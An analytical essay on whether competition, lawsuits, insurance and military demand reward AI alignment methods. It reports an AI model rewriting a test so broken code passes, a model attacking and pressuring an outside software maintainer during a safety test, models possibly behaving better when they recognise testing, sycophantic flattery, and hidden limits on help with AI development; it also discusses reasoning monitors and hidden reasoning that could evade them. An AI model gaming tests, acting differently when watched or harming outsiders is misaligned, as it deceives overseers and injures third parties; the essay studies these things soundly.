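The best-known example of a method that buyers want is the training behind InstructGPT. OpenAI's GPT-3 was good at continuing a text but bad at following instructions, so it might reply to a question with more questions. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained it on answers that people had written. They then trained it on learned feedback of the kind Leike and colleagues had proposed, based on people's rankings of its answers. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

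The training lowered scores on some standard tests, though mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text made the drop much smaller. A rival that skipped the method to avoid that drop would have had a much worse product.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI, argues that practical alignment work speeds up AI development by making AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He thinks newspapers would still barely mention AI if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. He compares alignment work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

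Some safety methods make AI systems more useful, which Nielsen presents as a dilemma for people who fear advanced AI. Under the selection argument this is an advantage, because developers who skip such methods lose out to competitors. But customers reward a method only for the improvements they can see, and a system that pleases its users could still have goals that nobody intended.

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe experiments in which a model altered a software test so that the existing code would pass, instead of making the code work. It had written beforehand that it would "fudge" the test. This is both deception and a product defect, since customers want working software. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to eliminate faked success that customers discover, but much less reason to look for fakes that customers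 miss. The experiments don't show how often paying customers encounter either kind.

### Teaching a reasoning model to refuse

The most precise measurements of how much safety methods reduce usefulness are for misuse safeguards. Developers use similar training and monitoring for alignment, though misuse safeguards are not themselves alignment methods.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how much usefulness a model loses when it is trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples. One set of examples gave a short, fixed thought before each refusal, and the other contained long chains of reasoning.

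| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With long-reasoning safety training | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With short-refusal safety training | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model safe but erased everything it had gained from learning to reason. Few developers would sell such a model. However, the method was crude. The training took about ten minutes on eight chips and included no ordinary reasoning problems to maintain the model's reasoning ability.

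The drop in performance also varied from model to model. A DeepSeek model lost just one point on a science test after the long-reasoning training, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on the same test and became no safer.

Later safety methods reduced models' usefulness less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reported a slight loss even with techniques designed to prevent it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several more of these techniques, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reported improving safety without reducing general reasoning ability in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

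Their method calculates two adjustments to the model's parameters at each training step, one that improves safety and one that improves reasoning. If the safety adjustment s conflicts with the reasoning adjustment r, which means that their product s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

s − (s·r / |r|²) r.

For example, in a model with only two parameters, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−3, 4), the corrected safety adjustment is (0, 4). The correction removes the −3, which would have undone some of the reasoning, and keeps most of the push toward safety. Strictly, this protects reasoning only when the steps are small.

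Sun and colleagues also had the model practice reasoning problems during safety training, and used another model to grade several answers to each prompt. Some of the tax has therefore moved from the finished system to the cost of training, which a developer pays once per model. Still, the loss was 7 to 31 points in early 2025 and roughly zero by late 2026, although the two studies used different models and tests.

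### Misuse filters became much cheaper

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, also a misuse safeguard, are separate AI models that check conversations for attempts to get help with things like chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared a guarded model with an unguarded one. The first version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

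A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the extra computing power had fallen to about 1% and that the system refused only 0.05% of harmless requests. The new system was also harder to trick.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happened. The researchers first replaced the original pair of classifiers with one that read each answer together with the question. It caught more attacks but used about 50% more compute. They then added a first check that needs very little compute because it reuses calculations the main model already makes while writing its answer. Only suspicious conversations go on to a more demanding check. The final system used a fortieth as much compute as the system without this first check. Applied to the original overhead of 23.7%, these changes imply an overhead of about 36%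 and then 0.9%, which agrees with Anthropic's figure.

Sharma and colleagues described the first version as practical to deploy, but Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later wrote that its drawbacks had limited its use. Developers may be more candid about a safeguard's drawbacks once they have an alternative with smaller ones.

Similar filters could help with alignment. Sharma and colleagues note that developers could adapt the classifiers to threats from misaligned models by changing the written rules behind them. But filtering requests about known weapons is probably easier than recognizing a kind of misbehavior nobody has seen before.

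### The price of readable reasoning

A person or another model can check a reasoning model's written steps for warning signs, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Delaney and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the cost to a developer of keeping this monitoring possible, relative to the benefit to society. This is a true alignment tax, unlike the cost of a misuse filter, because the monitoring can catch a system that pursues unintended goals.

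Keeping written reasoning readable seems to reduce performance very little. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test on a 7-billion-parameter model that tended to mix languages as it reasoned. Rewarding the model for sticking to one language left its mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered its coding scores. DeepSeek considered the reward consistent with human preferences because it made the output more readable. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training only for correct answers reduced readability only slightly, lowering a readability score by 2.1 points.

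Giving up hidden reasoning could reduce a model's usefulness more. A model that reasons this way passes lists of numbers, instead of words, from one step to the next. In *LaTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, explore each problem in hidden steps before writing out a solution. On all seven tests, writing everything out took 18% to 48% more tokens (the word fragments that models process) than this method, whose hidden steps were included in the count. Accuracy with hidden reasoning was the same or better on five of the tests. Two other models saved tokens less consistently, and both used more tokens with hidden reasoning on a set of school science questions.

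Hiding all of the reasoning worked less well. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested versions of a model with 1 billion parameters. The model solved 62% of a set of mathematics problems with written reasoning and about 56% with hidden reasoning. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 64% or 66% with hidden reasoning and 63% with written reasoning. But a version that answered immediately scored 68%, so those questions hardly required reasoning.

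Ferreira and colleagues also found that hiding the reasoning doesn't always prevent monitoring. They gave the models hints and tried to detect when a hint had changed the answer. The most consistent detector used the model's internal activity, and it worked whether the reasoning was written or hidden.

All these models are far smaller than the best commercial ones. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post accompanying Delaney and colleagues' paper, asks researchers to find out how much more efficient hidden reasoning would be, and so how large the tax is. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) considers it an open question whether frontier models will switch. Models first learn from human text, so moving them to purely hidden reasoning would probably take a lot of further training. For now, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026),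 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on how readable their models' reasoning is, though they define and measure it differently.

There is no sign that this tax has fallen, and it could easily rise. It depends on the best alternative to readable reasoning, so it grows whenever hidden reasoning improves. Customers may not object to a switch to hidden reasoning. Anthropic blocks requests that try to extract its Fable models' reasoning, so the switch would most affect the people monitoring the models.

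### Refusals, delays and human review

Anthropic's filters can make a model much less useful to a biologist even though their overhead is 1%. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with filters that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, Opus 5. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced these switches by about 85%. But Fable 5 still wouldn't answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. A drug company therefore couldn't use the model for much of what it wanted, although a law firm would be unaffected.

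Anthropic blocked so much because Fable 5 could outperform experts on some biological tasks. So a filter can become cheaper to run while the model becomes more dangerous, which forces the developer to block more.

The broad block also saved time. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. A test of the model's reasoning would not measure the refusals or the delay.

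A restriction still makes a system less useful when it is hidden from users. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologized for hidden limits on Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic decided to make the limits visible and warned that they might block more harmless requests while it refined them.

Human review remains time-consuming because people don't get faster when models do. Checking the 400 actions the purchasing agent takes in an hour took three hours and twenty minutes. In one version of Anthropic's filters, a first check that used little compute passed only about 10% of traffic on to a second check that used more. If a similar check could pick out the riskiest 10% of the agent's actions, an employee could review those 40 in twenty minutes. This would make review much less of a burden, as long as the first check didn't miss the actions that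 mattered.

### Methods that are costly and invisible

The selection argument needs a method that is expensive and whose benefit the buyer can't see. Current practice fits this description only in part.

| Practice | Main purpose | Does the buyer see the benefit? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Alignment | Yes | More than repaid by a better product |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Preventing misuse | Rarely | Near zero with the best recent method |
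| Misuse filters | Preventing misuse | Rarely | About 1% more computing power, but severe for some professions |
| Readable reasoning | Alignment | Rarely | Unknown at the frontier; up to 48% more tokens in a small model |
| Monitoring a company's own AI agents | Alignment | No | About 20% more computing power at OpenAI |
| Pausing training or release for safety work | Both | No | Weeks to months |

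The selection argument clearly applies to monitoring and pauses, and it will also apply to readable reasoning if hidden reasoning proves much more efficient at the frontier. It doesn't apply to training on human preferences, which does more than any other alignment method to make AI systems usable. The argument therefore doesn't cover alignment work in general, but it does cover some of the methods a developer would rely on to discover that a system had been hiding its real goals. A buyer comparing two products would have trouble telling which developer had used those methods.

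## Do customers, courts and insurers penalize unsafe AI?

A developer that skips an alignment method saves time and money, but if its systems cause harm, it may lose customers, face lawsuits or pay higher insurance premiums. Step 4 of the selection argument is true only if these penalties add up to less than the savings.

### Which defects competition punishes

Competition punishes defects that buyers notice and suffer from, because they can switch to another developer's product. The pressure is weaker if the harm falls on outsiders, comes years later or is more than the developer could ever pay for. A simple formula for the penalty a developer can expect in a year is

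p × q × min(H, W),

where p is the chance that the harm happens, q is the chance that the developer then has to pay for it, H is the size of the harm, and W is everything the developer has to lose.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion can save $10 million a year by skipping an alignment method, but doing so creates a 3% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. If the developer always has to pay for the harm, it can expect to lose $30 million a year and would make more money using the method. If it has to pay only one time in five, its expected loss falls to $6 million a year, so skipping the method is profitable even though society still expects to lose $30 million. Delay reduces the penalty further, because a company that discounts future profits at 15% a year treats a dollar lost in ten years like a loss of about 25 cents today.

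Buyers don't always pay for safety even when they are the ones at risk. In the 1950s, only about 2% of Ford buyers spent an extra $27 on seatbelts.

### Who pays for safety when many firms use the same AI

Most companies that use AI build their products on a model that someone else trained. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency faces reputational damage or fines, and the provider faces neither. Both can prevent accidents through extra safety training. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training uses data from its business and helps only that firm.

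The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much training to add, and chooses how much to sell. If the firms do any training of their own, each one stops when the useful safety data behind its AI reaches

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here b is the cost of avoidable accidents, β is how quickly more data prevents them, λ is the price of data, and A is how much a firm's profit rises when its costs fall. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the avoidable accidents. Doubling the penalty for each accident then leads firms to use 41% more data, which cuts avoidable accidents by 29%.

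Competition has two opposing effects on how much firms spend on safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. But each additional rival also leaves a firm with fewer sales, so it gains less from making each sale safer. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with moderately similar products, with β set to 1 and the safety choice of two competing firms indexed to 100.

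| Competing firms | Safety data each firm chooses | Amount that would maximize industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

Competing firms are thus safer than they would be if they all agreed on a level of safety, but ten firms are less safe than two. With enough firms, safety can rise again, because the provider collects fees from all of them and may eventually do all the training itself. Rivalry makes Tsoy's firms more careful because safety lowers their own costs, whereas in Gan's model of racing labs it made everyone less careful because the fastest lab won.

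The provider has a weaker incentive because it receives only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose it collects half of that benefit in subscription fees and has to quadruple its data to double the benefit. It then does only a quarter of the training that would maximize industry profit. The firms make up the difference, but at greater expense.

Making the provider liable doesn't necessarily improve safety. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody invests more in safety. Adding new liability does increase safety, unless the accidents are so hard to prevent that it mostly reduces profits.

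Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, and it assumes that somebody in the supply chain pays for every accident that matters and that more safety data never makes an AI less useful. The model therefore describes the kinds of harm for which step 4 is most likely to fail, and gives a good reason to think competition can improve safety in those cases.

### Customers who prefer flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said something felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

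The episode supports both sides. OpenAI selected a worse model because users approved of its individual answers, then reversed the decision within days because of public complaints. But the flattery was blatant, and users might not have complained about a milder version.

Experiments suggest that many people like milder flattery from an AI. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them, and then chose which to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

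*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly found that flattering answers increased people's trust in a model and their intention to return to it, although the same answers could harm their judgment. The harm comes later. Someone who asks about a quarrel with a friend gets a pleasant answer immediately, and may lose the friend months later without ever blaming the chatbot. This also harms the friend, who never used the chatbot.

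However, developers may not need flattery to keep their customers, although bluntness may put customers off. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with a bluntly objective one and two that flattered users to different degrees. People rated the ordinary assistant highest, at 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, and the objective one lowest, at 3.76 and 3.73. Discussions with all four were about the same length, at 3.3 to 3.6 exchanges.

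Some users notice flattery and dislike it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users reported a loss of trust in about 1.3% of the discussions analyzed, because praise from a system that praises everything is worthless. Other users welcomed the validation, and some said it was good for their mental health.

### Business buyers and investors

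Companies have more reason than individuals to care about errors, because they lose money on them. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites buyer surveys in which reliability and security are persistent obstacles to business use of AI. These surveys show that businesses want reliable systems, but not how much more they would pay for them. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer and took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). But its models were also among the most capable, so we can't tell from its revenue how much customers paid for caution.

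Neither the US Defense Department nor investors backed out of deals with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over two scandals involving its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and within a week the department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. In January 2026, while users were having Grok make sexualized pictures of real women, xAI announced $20 billion in new funding. The department and the investors had probably decided before the scandals, so neither deal shows how customers reacted.

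The pictures are also a clear case of an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses intimate images made without consent as an example of a market failure, because the product's cost doesn't reflect the harm to victims. Grok's users got the pictures they requested. Musk's companies restricted the feature after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, so the pressure came largely from governments and the public.

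Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 IPO filing that a severe incident could bring lawsuits, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. It also warned, EconoTimes reports, that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could weaken its competitive position. Anthropic did not say which risk was greater, which is the question in step 4. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* treats rogue AI as an ordinary operational risk that grows as agents gain more autonomy and access to real systems.

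According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could affect its business even if its own models weren't responsible. If customers and regulators blame the whole industry for one company's accident, the careless company bears only part of the penalty. For example, if an accident costs five developers $10 billion in lost business, split equally, the one that caused it loses $2 billion. Its four careful rivals lose $8 billion between them, on top of what they spent on safety.

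### What the lawsuits are about

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite flattery as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged, so courts may penalize a behavior that customers reward.

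*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that its product has "industry-leading age-specific protections". In August, OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter safeguards and parental controls. The lawsuits it already faced may have been part of the motive.

Lawsuits over false safety claims penalize dishonesty about safety more directly than they penalize danger, because a company that promises safety and falls short is easier to sue than one that never promised anything. A developer could respond by making its products safer or by making its advertisements vaguer.

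The states' earlier campaign against Meta gives some idea of what OpenAI might have to pay. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Newsroom America says that the same legal strategy won $942 million from Meta, which presumably covers something narrower. Any AI developer would take the larger amount seriously, since it exceeds Anthropic's revenue for half a year, but could much more easily treat the smaller one as a cost of doing business.

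Individuals have also filed dozens of suits against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group of lawyers, brought several more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, agreed to settle a suit over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). They also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

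eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* notes that the companies kept the terms secret. Secrecy weakens deterrence, because other developers can't tell how much a similar death would cost them. The cases did produce one useful ruling before they ended, which was that a chatbot app can count as a product. People harmed by it can therefore sue under the law that covers defective goods.

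Anthropic has also settled a large case, though over copyright rather than safety. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied, which is about 17 days of its revenue at the early 2026 rate. Most victims of unsafe AI have a harder case to make than copyright holders, who can prove what a developer took and hold a legal right with a monetary value.

### Proving that a chatbot caused the harm

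A victim who sues for damages generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 100 people in every million would suffer a certain harm anyway, and a chatbot raises the number to 150. The chatbot is responsible for 50 cases, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 150 is only a third. If courts relied on these statistics alone, every victim would lose, and the developer would pay nothing. If the chatbot raised the number to 250 instead, the chance would be 60%, and every victim would win, including the 100 who would have suffered the harm without it.

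Chatbot conversations are recorded, which gives courts unusually good evidence, but the record may not be enough to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. The parents of Bowen Wan allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter reduce her daily dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. Their lawyers may have to show both that she would have kept taking the drug without ChatGPT's help and that stopping it contributed to her death. No court has yet tested the claim, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

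Harm done by an agent acting on its own would be harder still to trace. The victim of a break-in may not know that an AI was responsible, let alone whose it was or who was using it. If the AI was an open-weight model that a user had modified, the developer could blame the user, who might not have the money to pay damages.

### Harm larger than the company

Damages also deter too little when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $2 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected penalty is no more than $1 billion a year. It would refuse to spend $2 billion a year on a method that removed the danger completely, even if courts worked perfectly and victims could prove their claims. Increasing the damages wouldn't help, because the developer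 couldn't pay them.

Lawsuits could not penalize the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Anthropic's IPO filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but its purpose is to warn people who might buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else.

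One remedy is to make developers pay for risk before anything goes wrong. If the law required a developer to carry enough insurance to cover the harm it might do, the insurer would charge for that risk every year and could give a discount for better safety. This would only work if insurers were willing to sell the cover.

### Why insurers are leaving AI out

Insurers are often moving to exclude AI risks rather than cover them. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because nothing in them excluded such losses. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that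 a review of state records found no filings of such exclusions in mid-2025 and 4,078 by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. One insurer can account for many records because it files separately in each state.

A filing only permits an insurer to use a clause. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who expected insurers to adopt the exclusions soon but didn't know how widely. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, writes that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

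Insurers are wary because a single fault can affect many customers at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line that passes a whole batch of defective goods, turning one error into thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have little history of losses on which to base prices.

An insurer can need far more money in reserve to sell the same policies if its customers' losses all happen at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and will rarely get more than 130 claims. If all the companies use the same AI model and it fails for everybody at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other one.

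The exclusions do not reward safety. Under ISO's broadest clause, a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim arising from that work, whether the AI came from a careful developer or a reckless one. An uninsured company does have more reason to choose a reliable system, since it will pay for any accident itself. But an insurer that had studied thousands of accidents could probably judge reliability much better.

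Insurers would also need to know which precautions work. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to insurers, says standard cybersecurity measures didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally has a commercial interest in saying so, but if the figure is even roughly right, insurers can't just reuse the checklists they use to price hacking risk.

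Some specialists do sell AI insurance. In 2025, insurers at the Lloyd's market in London began offering cover through a company called Armilla for losses from chatbots that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system first, so the terms can depend on how well it performs. This insurance could reward safer AI, but it covers failures that a customer can measure rather than harm to strangers. In the ordinary American market, Rosanes found no state-licensed insurer with a product that replaced the cover the exclusions remove.

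The developers themselves can't buy nearly enough insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with authors. The head of cyber risk at Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said the insurance industry lacks enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money instead. It had raised $60 billion, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).

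A developer that sets money aside can cover claims of ordinary size, but no outside insurer then checks its safety or charges it more for taking risks. Nor does this cover harm greater than the developer can pay for. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The economics website EconoFact notes that the largest AI companies are struggling to get as much insurance as they want. A law requiring full cover would therefore effectively ban the most dangerous systems, unless governments provided the insurance.

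### An attack on a stranger

In July 2026, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had neither sold nor bought the model. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so ordinary customers would not have been using it in this form.

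When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when the institute questioned the model separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful. A customer who asked the model about ethics before buying would have learned little about how it would behave.

If a paying customer's agent had done the same thing and succeeded, the customer might have been satisfied with the work and never looked at how the agent did it. The maintainer had no contract with Anthropic and might not have known that an AI was behind the accounts. Neither lost sales nor lawsuits would have given a developer much reason to prevent the attack. Anthropic did delay its own work by pausing some training for several weeks after this and another incident, but the pause was voluntary, and a developer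 that cared less could have carried on.

Courts may be starting to consider such cases. In their suits against OpenAI, the states also complain about rogue agents that commit computer crimes, citing the company's admissions about the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state can sue without having bought anything from OpenAI, so these suits could make developers pay for at least some of the harm they do to outsiders.

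### Which harms have a price

| Harm | Who suffers it | What makes the developer pay | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mistakes in a customer's work | The customer | Lost sales and lower fees | Largely |
| Injury or death of a user | The user and their family | Lawsuits, if they can prove the cause | Partly |
| One fault that hits thousands of businesses | Customers, often without insurance | Lost sales and lawsuits afterward | Partly |
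| Flattery that leads to bad decisions | The user, later, and people around them | Complaints and state lawsuits, though some users prefer it | Hardly |
| An agent's attack on an outsider | The outsider | Lawsuits, if the victim can trace it | Hardly |
| A catastrophe larger than the developer | Everyone | Bankruptcy at most | Hardly |

Step 4 is therefore usually false for alignment methods that prevent visible mistakes, since a developer that skips them will lose customers. It is much more likely to be true for methods that mainly protect outsiders or prevent a catastrophe. But a single method can do both. If the agents that fake test results are also the ones that would attack strangers, customers who demand honest test results help protect strangers too.

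Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, as you would expect if training against bad behavior in general carried over to cases that no customer sees. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they recognized the test.

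## Do armed forces and states favor controllable AI or the most capable AI?

Armies have more reason than most buyers to worry about AI that behaves well only during tests, because they may connect it to weapons. They also have more reason to take risks, because they could lose a war. In the military version of the selection argument, an army that has people approve every attack loses to one whose machines decide faster. The usual reply is that armies will demand control anyway, because a weapon that its commander can't predict or stop is a bad weapon.

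Which is right depends on how quickly the decision must be made. Suppose a ship detects twelve missiles 20 kilometers away, each flying at 700 meters per second. They will arrive in about 29 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve only two in that time, so a ship that requires this approval would probably sink. But a general choosing where to attack next week gains almost nothing from having the answer an hour sooner.

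People can also control a weapon without approving every shot. The officer could switch on the ship's defenses when an attack begins, allow them to fire only at fast objects from one direction, and turn them off if something goes wrong. This takes seconds in total rather than seconds per missile.

People who stress speed fear defeat by a faster enemy, while people who stress control usually fear a weapon that hits the wrong target, breaks down or keeps firing after an order to stop. Officers can look for such faults in exercises and have good reason to fix them.

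A misaligned system might show none of these faults. If it obeys only because disobedience would get it switched off, it will pass the same exercises as an aligned one, but could behave differently in a real war. Even if the system is honest, after 3,000 decisions without a serious error, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about one in a thousand, and only if war resembles the exercises.

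An army would be among the first victims if its own weapon attacked it, so it can't ignore this danger as easily as a company can ignore harm to strangers. But it will pay only for safety measures it believes it needs. Military demand for control is therefore good evidence that armies will pay for reliable weapons, but much weaker evidence that they will pay to find hidden goals in AI systems.

### Nuclear locks and the Patriot

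Nuclear weapons pose the same conflict between readiness and control. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma, because the weapons must always work when a leader orders their use and must never go off otherwise. A lock helps prevent a detonation no leader ordered, but it can also interfere with an ordered one if the code arrives late.

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A safety engineer at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, mainly to stop anyone from using them without permission. The crew of a locked weapon can't arm it without a code from higher command.

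Many officers disliked the code locks on nuclear weapons because a missing code could make a weapon useless in war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that when Minuteman missiles got locks, commanders set the code to eight zeros so that it wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force denied ever using that code. If Blair was right, commanders kept the locks but made them ineffective because they thought the locks put them at a disadvantage, much as the selection argument predicts.

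Still, the locks stayed in use through decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union, which also kept people in charge despite great pressure to act quickly. Its Perimeter system, in service from 1985, could send launch orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to the journalist David Hoffman, Soviet planners considered making the system fully automatic but left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

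In this case, two fierce rivals both accepted a disadvantage for the sake of control. But they never fought the war in which the delay would have mattered. Unlike a bomb with a lock, a misaligned AI might also look for ways around its controls.

The US Army used its Patriot air-defense system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board the plane. Soon afterward, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting the F-16. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. When a commander ordered launchers made ready, a battery in automatic mode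 fired.

Keeping a human in the loop was not enough to protect the Tornado. A person approved the shot, but the crew had too little time and information to do much besides trust the computer. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system was too automatic for a sky full of friendly aircraft and recommended giving operators more control. The board also credited Patriot with success against all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, a task that leaves little time for human judgment, and the Army kept the system.

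Visible accidents thus led to demands for better control, but militaries did not abandon a useful weapon. For faults that kill friendly troops in front of witnesses, this supports the reply to the selection argument, though neither incident involved a machine with goals of its own.

### What the United States and China ask for

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each attack. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, and if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

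The directive exempts some defenses from this review, including supervised systems that protect ships and bases from sudden missile attacks. Its rules on human approval are therefore least strict where speed matters most. Officials can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

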